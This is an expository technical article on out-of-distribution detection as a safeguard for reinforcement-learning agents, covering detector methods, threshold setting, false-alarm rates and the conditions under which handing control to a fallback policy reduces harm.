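# Out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard for reinforcement-learning agents

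## What the safeguard consists of and what "out of distribution" means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for flagging inputs to a machine-learning system that differ from its training data. Researchers have proposed it as a safety measure for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions. When an input is flagged, something more cautious takes over control of the machine from the learned program.

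*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to apply the idea to agents built on neural networks. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with the first practical method they know of. Sedlmeier's team trained an agent to walk from the left half of a small grid to the right half, then swapped the two sides and checked whether the agent's uncertainty rose. Novelty detection for neural networks in general is older and goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

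### A robot arm learns to move a box

A simulated robot arm from *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The arm has to pick up a box from a table and carry it to a target. At each time step, its controller receives a state, here 25 numbers that describe the gripper, the box and the target. The controller returns an action, four numbers that command the gripper's movement, and the simulator computes the next state. This step from one state through an action to the next is a transition. The controller also receives a reward of −1 if the box has not reached the target and 0 if it has. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and each episode begins with the box and the target in new random places.

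The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy π to make the expected return as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we ignore γ, an arm that delivers the box in ten steps scores about −10 and one that takes thirty steps about −30, so training favours speed. The reward has no separate penalty for dropping the box. Haider and colleagues instead count a drop as a safety-critical event if the box falls to the floor or the table from a height of more than 10 cm.

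After three million training steps, the policy succeeds about 99% of the time, as long as only the starting positions of the box and the target change. Developers then freeze and deploy it. The underlying formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The state's 25 numbers don't include the weight of the box. This omission is harmless while the weight stays constant, because the policy has adapted to it, but once the weight changes, the state lacks information that matters for the future.

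### One time step with the safeguard switched on

The policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose constants are set in training. It turns any 25 numbers into four, but training shapes those four only for states close to the ones the arm visited. In other states the network still produces an action, which may be sensible or wild. That action has the same form as any other, so the motors carry it out. Giving the network an extra output for "unknown" would not solve the problem by itself, because the network would have to learn when to use it from examples of unfamiliar states, which the training data lack.

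The safeguard sits outside the policy and has three parts: a detector, which scores how unfamiliar each state or transition is; a threshold, above which the score counts as an alarm; and a fallback policy, which takes control after an alarm. Suppose the developers of a robot arm have recorded 100 ordinary episodes, fitted a detector to them and set the threshold at 2.0. At step 30, the policy proposes an action, the detector gives the new state a score of 0.7, and the arm carries out the action. At step 31, the score is 2.6, so the system discards the policy's action and uses the fallback policy's instead. In the study by Haider and colleagues, the fallback is to leave every motor still.

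Stopping suits a robot arm above a table better than a car on a motorway. For a car, Nasvytis and colleagues suggest parking at the roadside, and Sedlmeier and colleagues mention a human supervisor. A detector that scores transitions is always one step late, because its score depends on the state that the last action led to.

The threshold is hard to choose because developers cannot tune it on the events they fear. If they had data from those events, they could train on it. Haider and colleagues therefore use only ordinary data and set the threshold so that 99% of ordinary steps fall below it. One ordinary step in a hundred therefore sets off an alarm, an average of one per 100-step episode. Raising the threshold reduces needless interruptions but causes more missed or late alarms.

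### Unfamiliar by what measure?

For an image classifier, a picture is out of distribution if it shows something that isn't on the classifier's list of classes. A robot arm has no such list, so someone has to decide which things the detector should compare. Haider and colleagues set out a range of definitions of "out of distribution".

The strictest definition treats as unknown any state, transition or whole episode that the agent did not encounter directly in training. It appeals to safety engineers because they already know how the agent behaves in every case that counts as known. But when a state consists of 25 continuous measurements, almost no state recurs exactly, so the alarm would sound almost constantly. The other definitions are looser and also count cases similar to those in training as known.

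A detector can compare two states by measuring the distance between the lists of numbers that represent them. It can compare two trajectories by adding up these distances step by step. One odd result is that a path with the same shape as the training paths but farther away counts as stranger than a nearby path with an entirely different shape. Another approach is to compare dynamics by checking whether the state that follows an action is the one the training environment would have produced.

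A context is a property, such as friction or weight, that stays fixed within an episode and distinguishes one environment from others in the same family. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) treats new contexts as in distribution if they require interpolation and out of distribution if they require extrapolation. By this definition, a box of a new weight is in distribution if the arm has trained with both lighter and heavier boxes. The task can also change. An arm that learned to pick up boxes and now has to throw them will encounter very different states, even though the world is unchanged. Haider and colleagues also list similarity in meaning, for which they know of no general measure, and similarity in future reward, which is hard to use because the reward signal is usually unavailable after deployment.

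These definitions conflict even in ordinary cases. One change that Haider and colleagues test is a box that weighs twenty times as much as the training box. This box is unfamiliar by context from the first step. It is familiar by single state while it stands on the table, since its position and speed are normal. It becomes unfamiliar by dynamics when the gripper starts to push or lift it, because it then moves differently from the training box. A box of normal weight at the edge of the table is unfamiliar by single state but familiar by dynamics, because its position is unusual and its physics are ordinary.

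A fault can also lie in the timing of observations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) replaces each recorded observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. The agent visited every state in the altered record, so a detector that checks states one at a time cannot find the fault. Detecting the lag requires comparing each state with the preceding states or actions.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, construct an even harder case. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera works properly. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera shows a mirror image. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both conditions, so its observations may not reveal either change until it moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

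Wibowo and colleagues find that researchers use the term "distributional shift" inconsistently, and they propose specifying which of five components changed: the starting states, how states produce observations, how the hardware or software executes the policy, the transition dynamics, or the reward. Nasvytis and colleagues divide changes more coarsely, into sensory anomalies (changes in what the agent observes) and semantic anomalies (changes in how the environment behaves). Under either scheme, a claim that a detector catches OOD situations is of little use unless its maker specifies which changes the detector covers and how it measures similarity.

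### Where the unknown comes from

Haider and colleagues trace unfamiliar situations to three causes. The environment may change after training. The agent may have explored too little, so that even in an unchanged environment it knows only one region or has never met a rare event. Or it may have learned too little from what it did meet, because the network was too small, training was insufficient, or later learning overwrote earlier learning. Developers could in principle find gaps in exploration and learning by testing more in the training environment, but this testing cannot reveal changes that happen after training. Haider and colleagues' experiments cover only those later changes.

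Too little exploration is a more serious problem for agents than for classifiers, whose labels do not affect the inputs they receive next. Mittag and colleagues stress that an agent's actions help to produce its future inputs, so one poor action can carry it from well-practised states into ones it has never visited. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, this would not count as a distributional shift, because no component of the interaction has changed. It should still count for the safeguard, because the policy is no better prepared for an unvisited state that was always in the environment than for a newly added one.

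Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate a similar division with a traffic-sign detector for a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the engineers designed the car for. A rare European sign lies within them, but appears in so few training images that the model may not learn it. The model fails to learn a third sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. This last gap is a problem for OOD detection because, if the sign is well represented in the training data, a detector that measures similarity to those data will probably score it as familiar, whether or not the model recognizes it.

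### Unfamiliar and harmful are different properties

Haider and colleagues state plainly that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision. A familiar one need not lead to a safe decision either, which leaves four combinations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The box stands mid-table and the arm delivers it. | The box stands where it often stood in training, but the arm never learned a reliable grip there and drops it. |
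| Unfamiliar | The box starts near the table's edge and the arm delivers it anyway. | The box is twice as large in each dimension and falls from the gripper. |

Car-safety engineers already use a grid like this. The standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, and has a section on "the four scenario areas". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for meeting the standard, explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to minimize the set of unknown, hazardous scenarios.

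An OOD detector can tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones (the rows of the table), but not safe situations from harmful ones (the columns). In the bottom-left cell, an alarm stops an arm that was doing fine, and with a poor fallback policy the interruption could itself cause an accident. In the top-right cell, the situation is harmful but familiar, so the detector raises no alarm. How much the safeguard can help therefore depends on how far unfamiliar and harmful situations overlap in a given application, which no definition can settle in advance.

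Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a pure OOD detector fires on any novel situation, including those the policy can handle. Their system, built for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards, raises an alarm only if, over a short window, the observations are unfamiliar and the actions the policy proposes for the same observation show high uncertainty. This should prevent many needless stops, but the system raises no alarm when the policy settles on one wrong action in an unfamiliar situation.

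### How researchers grade a detector

Most studies grade detectors on whether they recognise a shift, using a few standard measures. Suppose a detector has scored 20 time steps from ordinary episodes and 20 from episodes in which the experimenters changed something:

| Score | Ordinary steps | Shifted steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 16 |

At a threshold of 4, the detector flags 16 of the 20 shifted steps (a true-positive rate of 80%) and none of the 20 ordinary steps (a false-positive rate of 0%). Catching 95% of the shifted steps requires lowering the threshold to 1.5. At that threshold, the detector also flags six of the 20 ordinary steps, so its FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, is 30%.

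AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted step scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The shifted step scores higher in 362 of the table's 400 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.905. That looks respectable, but at the 95% setting the same detector would interrupt almost a third of normal operation.

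Some studies define FPR95 the opposite way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey that covers work on images, defines it as the share of shifted samples that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal samples through. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses the same definition and notes that other studies do the reverse. Under this definition, a threshold just above 3 in the example lets through all the ordinary steps and four of the 20 shifted ones, so the same detector has an FPR95 of 20%. Mittag and colleagues treat the shifted steps as the ones to catch, which gives the earlier definition.

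The labels deserve as much suspicion as the formulas. In one of their evaluations, Haider and colleagues label every step of a disturbed episode as out of distribution. With the heavy box, this includes the steps before the gripper touches it, when none of the 25 numbers the detector receives differs from a normal episode. The evaluation still counts it as an error if the detector doesn't flag those steps.

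Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a shift to the first alarm. If no alarm comes, Mittag and colleagues record the detection at the last step of the episode, so an average delay mixes slow detections with missed ones. Suppose the arm's joints begin to stiffen at step 40 and the first alarm comes at step 46. That six-step delay leaves time to act if the box would fall at step 60, but not if it fell at step 44.

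## How detectors score unfamiliar situations

Developers usually fit a detector to records of the trained policy running in normal conditions, without any examples of faults. The detector then scores each new step by how far it departs from those records. Methods differ mainly in whether they compare single states, the link between one state and the next, or a stretch of several steps. The choice matters for the robot arm with the box twenty times too heavy, because none of the 25 numbers in the state looks unusual until the arm tries to move the box.

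### Distance and density

The nearest-neighbour method stores the states from ordinary episodes and scores a new state by its distance to the closest of them. Using the k-th closest instead makes the score less sensitive to one odd record:

$$z(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

Developers first have to bring the 25 numbers to a common scale, because otherwise a position in millimetres would outweigh an angle in radians.

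Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean μ of the ordinary states and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues compute it as

$$z(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Take just two of the arm's numbers, the sideways positions of the gripper and the box. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 10 cm and their correlation is 0.9, because the arm usually carries the box along. If both are 10 cm to the right of their averages, the score is about 1. If the gripper is 10 cm to the right and the box 10 cm to the left, the score is 20, although each number on its own is as ordinary as before.

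The formula assumes that ordinary states form a single cloud, roughly the shape of an ellipse. If the box always started near the left or right edge of the table, the mean would lie in the middle, and a box in the middle would get the lowest score of all. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem, and so does kernel density estimation, which places a small hump of probability on each of the n stored states and adds the humps up:

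$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right), \qquad z(x) = -\log\big(\hat p(x) + \epsilon\big)$$

Here K is the shape of the hump, h is its width, d is the number of measurements in a state, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The method works less well as d grows, because even ordinary states then lie far apart and no single width suits them all.

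A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the ordinary states. Its score is

$$z(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

where k measures the similarity of two states, and training chooses the weights α and the offset ρ. A positive score means that the state lies outside the boundary. Most of the weights end up at zero, so the detector has to keep only the states on or beyond the boundary. The developer sets a cap on the share of training states that may fall outside. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, mention earlier robotics work that applied a support vector machine to a neural network's compressed version of the data.

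All these methods catch faults that cause unusual readings or combinations of readings, such as a sensor that suddenly reads too high. They miss the heavy box while it stands still, and they can miss a disturbance that a good policy corrects. In CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, Haider and colleagues found that the policy countered even strong disturbances. The cart and pole stayed in states that were common in training, so the state-based detectors had little to detect.

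The same experiments revealed a source of false alarms. In CartPole and in Pusher, a task for a simulated robot arm, each episode begins with a short movement to a stable position, where the robot then stays. This movement was familiar, since every training episode contained it, but it was so short that few of the recorded states came from it. Density-based detectors therefore scored it as stranger than later steps in which something had actually changed.

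One remedy is to give the detector more than the state. Haider and colleagues also ran nearest neighbours on combinations of state, action and next state. With that input, the score can rise as soon as a heavy box fails to follow the gripper, because the box ends up in a different place in every stored example of that action.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder f compresses the state into a few numbers, and the decoder g tries to restore the original from them. Developers train the pair on ordinary states only and use the remaining error as the score:

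$$z(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

Compression forces the networks to exploit regularities in the data. If the gripper and the box always move sideways together in that data, a very simple autoencoder could store one number for both positions and restore them almost perfectly. When the gripper is 10 cm to the right and the box 10 cm to the left, that one number cannot represent both positions, so the decoder puts each at zero and the squared errors add up to 200.

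In the same example, the method fails if the gripper and the box are both 100 cm to the right, far beyond anything in training. One number still describes both positions, so the reconstruction error is zero, whereas the Mahalanobis score would be about 105. Larger autoencoders are less predictable, but Mittag and colleagues warn that they can also reproduce some unfamiliar inputs too well. This method also misses the heavy box on the table, because the autoencoder was trained on exactly such states.

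### Disagreement within an ensemble

Networks trained separately on the same task tend to produce similar outputs where data are plentiful and different outputs where data are scarce. The spread of their outputs can serve as a score for how unfamiliar a situation is. The detector that Sedlmeier's team published in 2019 for a grid-walking agent also uses this kind of uncertainty.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, used ten networks for a simulated car that has to cross a junction. Each network estimates a Q-value, which is the return the car can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each new experience enters each network's memory with a probability of one half, so the ten networks learn from different data. Every network also includes a second, random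 part:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Training adjusts each network's f but leaves its randomized prior function, p, fixed. The prior's weight, β, is 1 in this study. In states that the car visits often, f learns to compensate for its prior, so the ten sums f + βp come out nearly equal. In rarely visited states, f has had little training, so the random priors still make the sums differ. The spread therefore stays high for rare events within the training conditions as well as for new ones.

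The score is the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean, known as the coefficient of variation:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\operatorname{std}_k\, Q_k(s,a)}{\operatorname{mean}_k\, Q_k(s,a)}$$

Suppose there are only five networks. If their value estimates for an action are 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, the score is about 0.02. If the estimates are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the score is 0.33. Hoel and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 and apply it to each action separately. The car takes the action with the highest mean estimate among those under the limit. If no action qualifies, it switches to the fallback, which is to give way with harder braking than usual.

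Dividing by the mean is unreliable in a task like this one, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Q-values of 0.01 and 0.03 barely differ, yet their coefficient of variation is 0.5. A negative mean, which suggests that the networks predict a crash, makes the ratio negative, so it is always below a limit of 0.2 and the check accepts it. A safe implementation would need at least to divide by the absolute value of the mean, and probably to check the mean separately.

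An ensemble can also predict the next state instead of the value of an action. In OOD-RL-Bench, the disagreement score is the average squared distance of M predictions from their common mean:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

Neither this formula nor the Q-value ensemble's score uses the state that actually follows. When the arm starts to lift the heavy box, both kinds of ensemble receive the same inputs as they would with a normal box, so they return the same low scores. Disagreement may rise a few steps later if the failed lift leads to states that the arm rarely visited in training.

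### Prediction error

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A detector that compares this prediction with what happens can detect the heavy box from the first failed lift. The best-known detector of this type is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023.

To build it, they recorded 50 episodes of the trained policy and used 90% of the data to train five neural networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Its output for each number in the next state is a mean and a variance, which together define a bell curve. The variance covers randomness in the environment itself, and the differences among the five networks cover gaps in their knowledge. At each step in deployment, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in total, and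 waits for the real one. The score is the smallest error among them:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\; \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

where m runs over the five networks, k over the 200 samples, and d is the number of measurements in the state. Consider just one measurement, how far the box rises in the next step, and just three samples, which predict 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3 cm:

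| | Normal box | Heavy box |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rise | 2.0 cm | 0.1 cm |
| Smallest squared error | 0.01 | 2.89 |
| Variance of the three predictions | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The variance is identical in both columns because it depends only on the predictions. Haider and colleagues tested variance as an alternative to prediction error, and it consistently did worse. They suspect that the networks often make similar, confident and wrong predictions for disturbed states.

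Taking the minimum error means that one good prediction out of 1,000 is enough to classify a step as normal. This rule worked better in tests than the mean, median or maximum error. In theory, with enough samples, one would land near almost any outcome, but this problem did not appear with 200 samples per network. The tests also included scoring a step by the probability density that the networks assign to the real next state. With many measurements, tiny errors can make that density very low even on ordinary steps, and the sampling method had its largest advantage in the tasks with the most measurements.

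PEDM detects changes in physics and motor faults. When a motor sticks, for instance, the machine's movement no longer matches the command logged from the policy. Because the model takes the action as an input, it can detect a disturbance even if the policy then corrects it. It is much less sensitive to very small disturbances. In the 2023 experiments, it missed most changes of about 1%, though these barely affected the policy's reward.

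Prediction error also fails to flag unfamiliar situations where the physics is ordinary. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that every transition in an unfamiliar situation can still be perfectly predictable. The box of normal weight at the edge of the table is one example.

No detector can pick up a change in a part of the environment that the policy never leads the agent to explore. *Galilai* (Sontakke, Iota and Hu, 2021) raises this problem and argues for detection through active experiments. For example, a robot arm that gave each new box a small test push would detect extra weight before trying to carry the box across the table.

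A large error isn't always a sign of trouble, because some moments are hard to predict even under normal conditions. A gripper touching a box is harder to predict than one moving through empty air. The detector that Mittag and colleagues recommend, ACTI-Forward, corrects for this in three stages. A network predicts how the state will change, and the detector treats the network's errors as draws from a bell-shaped distribution estimated on ordinary data. The raw score is the negative log-likelihood of the real transition:

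$$\ell_t = -\log q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Up to a constant, this is half the Mahalanobis score of the prediction error. The detector then compares the raw score with the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of ordinary scores at the same time step, and averages the results over the last 20 steps:

$$z_t = \frac{|\ell_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19} z_{t-j}$$

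Because of the absolute value, a step that is unusually easy to predict also counts as strange. The correction by time step assumes that step 30 of one episode resembles step 30 of another. That assumption holds for a robot that repeats one task, but less well for a car in traffic.

Averaging smooths out isolated spikes but delays detection. Suppose ordinary values of z average 0.8 and the threshold for S is 1.5. A severe fault that gives z = 40 lifts the average above the threshold in one step. A milder fault that gives z = 4 raises the average by 0.16 per step, so it takes five steps to cross the threshold. Mittag and colleagues measured this trade-off on a related version with a second network that runs transitions backwards. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of not averaging made shifted steps easier to tell from normal ones but raised the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2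 steps. The second network brought no significant benefit, so they advise leaving it out.

### Patterns over several steps

Some faults look harmless at every step. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which produces a run of similar errors instead of random ones. In their tests, the sensor noise stays equally strong, but at some point each error begins to resemble the previous one or the one two steps back. A dynamics model trained with random noise already predicts a wide range of possible readings, and readings with the new errors mostly fall within that range.

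The detector DEXTER uses the last ten states. It treats each measurement as a separate time series and computes statistics on it, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports 794 statistics per measurement. For a robot arm with 25 measurements, that would come to 19,850 at every step.

DEXTER scores each list with an isolation forest, a collection of random trees fitted to ordinary data. Each tree repeatedly splits the data on a random statistic at a random cut-off until every point is alone. An unusual point is separated after only a few splits, so the fewer splits a point needs on average across the trees, the higher its score. DEXTER uses one forest per measurement and averages their scores.

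Because the forests work separately, DEXTER can miss a change in how two measurements relate. A box too heavy to rise produces a flat line for its height, but so does every normal box before the arm picks it up. The flat line is odd only when the gripper is moving upward. Averaging also weakens the signal from a local fault, since a single bad sensor affects only one of the arm's 25 forests. The statistics also take time to compute. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, DEXTER needed 4 to 117 milliseconds per step, compared with about 0.2 for PEDM. A robot that acts 100 times a second has only 10 milliseconds per step.

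DEEDEE, which appeared in October 2025, keeps the ten-step window and the forests but cuts the 794 statistics to two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how close the latest value, x₁₀, is to the nine before it:

$$k = s \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

Aljaafari and colleagues set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on a separate set of 100 episodes. If a tuning set includes examples of the faults, the detector no longer relies on ordinary data alone.

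Shuffling the first nine values in a window changes neither statistic, so a fault that only reordered them would leave the window's score unchanged. Surprisingly, DEEDEE still responds to patterns over time. Aljaafari and colleagues leave the reason open, but simple arithmetic suggests one. If ten readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the errors largely cancel and their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If each error instead has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one, the errors cancel much less and the standard deviation of their mean is about 0.92. Correlated errors therefore make the window's mean vary almost three times as much.

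The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a much older technique, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It works on top of any other score e and adds up small excesses over time:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here ν is the normal average of the score, and k is the margin by which a score must exceed ν before it raises the sum. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 3. A lasting fault that raises the score to 2 adds 0.5 per step and triggers the alarm at the seventh step. A single spike to 4 adds only 2.5, and the sum returns to zero over the next five ordinary steps. The method therefore suits slow wear, such as a stiffening joint, but can miss a brief, violent event.

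### Setting the threshold from ordinary data

None of these scores has a natural cut-off, so researchers usually set aside some ordinary episodes, compute the detector's scores on them and choose the threshold from the results. These episodes have to be separate from those used for fitting, because a network makes smaller errors on data it has trained on. The problem is extreme with nearest neighbours, since each stored state is its own closest neighbour, at a distance of zero. Mittag and colleagues therefore used 30 episodes per policy to fit the detectors, 20 to measure the normal profile at each time step, and another 20 to set the threshold.

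The threshold is often set at a percentile of the scores from ordinary episodes. When Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile, almost all their detectors flagged about 5% of the steps in new ordinary episodes, as intended. That is still about 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. Hoel and colleagues chose a more lenient threshold. On test episodes like those in training, the score of the chosen action averaged about 0.04, and 99% of the values were below 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.2. They leave a more systematic way of choosing it to future work.

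The alarm threshold can also be set at the highest score in the ordinary data, but that score depends on how much data there is. If steps were independent, a new ordinary step would exceed the maximum of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n+1). Haider and colleagues set aside five episodes per task. For Pusher, with 150 steps per episode, this probability would be 1 in 751. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 1,000 steps per episode, it would be 1 in 5,001, so the same rule would produce far fewer false alarms per step.

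In HalfCheetah, the maximum score was too high a threshold. The mean worked better by the F1 measure, which balances missed steps against false alarms. But about half of the steps in that test came after a disturbance had begun. The mean would be a poor threshold for a robot that works normally nearly all the time, because a large share of its ordinary steps would set off the alarm.

### False alarms add up

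A false-alarm rate of 1% per step sounds low, but a detector makes a new decision at every step. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps would be

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is about 39% for 50 steps and over 99% for 500. To keep the chance for 500 steps down to 1%, developers would need a rate of about 1 in 50,000 per step. Estimating the matching threshold would take several times 50,000 ordinary steps, since a score that high would turn up only about once in that many.

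A cheaper idea is to hand over control only after several alarms in a row. Three consecutive false alarms at 1% each have a probability of one in a million at any given point. The table compares the rules for independent steps, and then for false alarms that always come in blocks of five while the overall rate stays at 1%:

| Handover after | 50 independent steps | 500 independent steps | 500 steps, alarms in blocks of five |
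|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 39% | 99% | 63% |
| Two in a row | 0.5% | 5% | 63% |
| Three in a row | 0.005% | 0.05% | 63% |

Waiting for three consecutive alarms delays the handover by two steps compared with a single alarm, if the detector flags every step after a shift. If it flags each shifted step with a probability of 80%, the average wait grows from 1.25 steps to almost 5. At 50%, it grows from 2 steps to 14. The delay grows most for weak faults, which are already slow to detect.

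The last column of the table, where false alarms arrive in blocks of five, is closer to what happens in practice. An awkward grip on the box lasts for several steps and raises the score in all of them. Some detectors also create blocks by design, since successive ACTI-Forward scores share 19 of their 20 terms and successive DEXTER windows share nine of their ten states. With blocks there are fewer separate incidents, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps drops from 99% to 63%. But every block contains three alarms in a row, so the stricter rule no longer helps.

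DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER with a cumulative sum, deals with this by counting episodes instead of steps. Nasvytis and colleagues record the highest sum that each ordinary episode reaches and set the threshold so that only 1% of the episodes exceed it. Those episodes already include any blocks of high scores, so the method doesn't need to assume that steps are independent. It needs many episodes, because with 100, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two highest sums.

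In the published pseudocode for DEXTER+C, the sum resets to zero whenever it would turn negative during operation, but not during calibration. Since this reset can only raise the highest sum, a system built exactly as printed would probably interrupt more than 1% of ordinary episodes. The threshold also applies only to episodes of the length used for calibration. DEXTER+C has no margin k, so on ordinary data its sum rises and falls instead of steadily returning to zero, and it has far more chances to exceed the threshold if a machine runs ten times longer without a restart.

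## What theory can and cannot guarantee

A detector that recognises every unfamiliar situation can still make an agent more dangerous if its alarms come too late or if handing over control causes harm. A simple calculation shows when the safeguard is worth having.

### The break-even condition

Call an episode hazardous if the learned policy would cause harm in it without a safeguard, and let p be the share of episodes that are hazardous. Suppose that no other episode causes harm. Without a safeguard, the rate of harm is p.

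With the safeguard, the detector raises a timely alarm in a hazardous episode with probability d, and the fallback policy then prevents the harm with probability r. In every other episode, there is a probability f of a needless handover, and each needless handover causes harm with probability h. The new rate of harm is

$$H = p\,(1 - d\,r) + (1-p)\,f\,h$$

which is lower than p exactly when

$$p\,d\,r > (1-p)\,f\,h$$

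The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. They all assume that d is 65% and r is 90%:

| Hazardous episodes (p) | Needless handovers (f) | Harm per needless handover (h) | Harm without safeguard | Harm with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 1% | 1.21% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.054% |

With 10% needless handovers and a fairly harmless fallback, the safeguard cuts harm by more than half. With 80% needless handovers and a slightly worse fallback, it adds harm, even though the detector catches the same number of hazards. If only one episode in 10,000 is hazardous, even the better version raises harm more than fivefold, because a safeguard on a good policy has little harm to prevent but just as many chances to interfere. With the better version's values of f and h, the safeguard breaks even when about one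 episode in 1,170 is hazardous.

A handover can be needless even when the detector is right. If a box starts near the table's edge and the arm would have delivered it anyway, an alarm correctly flags an unfamiliar situation but still counts towards f. A detector that gets better at detecting harmless shifts can therefore make the safeguard worse.

The condition also bears on the choice of threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both d and f, and it pays as long as

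$$p\,r\,\Delta d > (1-p)\,h\,\Delta f$$

With p at 1% and h at 0.5%, each extra percentage point of needless handovers must add at least 0.55 points of timely detection. If p falls to 0.01%, it must add about 56 points, which is hardly possible unless the detector starts with almost no alarms.

This analysis weights all harms equally. If needless braking causes dented bumpers and the hazards are fatal crashes, developers should weight the harms by severity, which makes the safeguard look much better.

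### Recoverable states and the Simplex architecture

An alarm counts towards d only if it comes while the state is still recoverable, meaning that the fallback policy could take over at that moment and avoid harm from then on. For example, freezing the robot arm's motors can prevent a drop while the gripper still holds the box firmly, but once the box is in the air, no command to the motors can stop the fall.

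Whether an agent can recover depends on its fallback as well as its state. A car approaching a stationary lorry may be too close to avoid a crash if its fallback can only brake, but not if the fallback can also swerve.

Reachability analysis is a way to calculate which states are recoverable. It needs a model F of the dynamics and a set W of all the disturbances that could occur, such as gusts of wind:

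$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad w_t \in W$$

The calculation starts with the set R₀ of all states that are not themselves harmful. Each round removes the states from which the fallback policy, π_b, could end up outside the set under some disturbance:

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, s \in R_k : F(s, \pi_b(s), w) \in R_k \ \text{for all } w \in W \,\}$$

After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the fallback stays safe for at least k steps. The states that remain after every round form the recoverable set, R.

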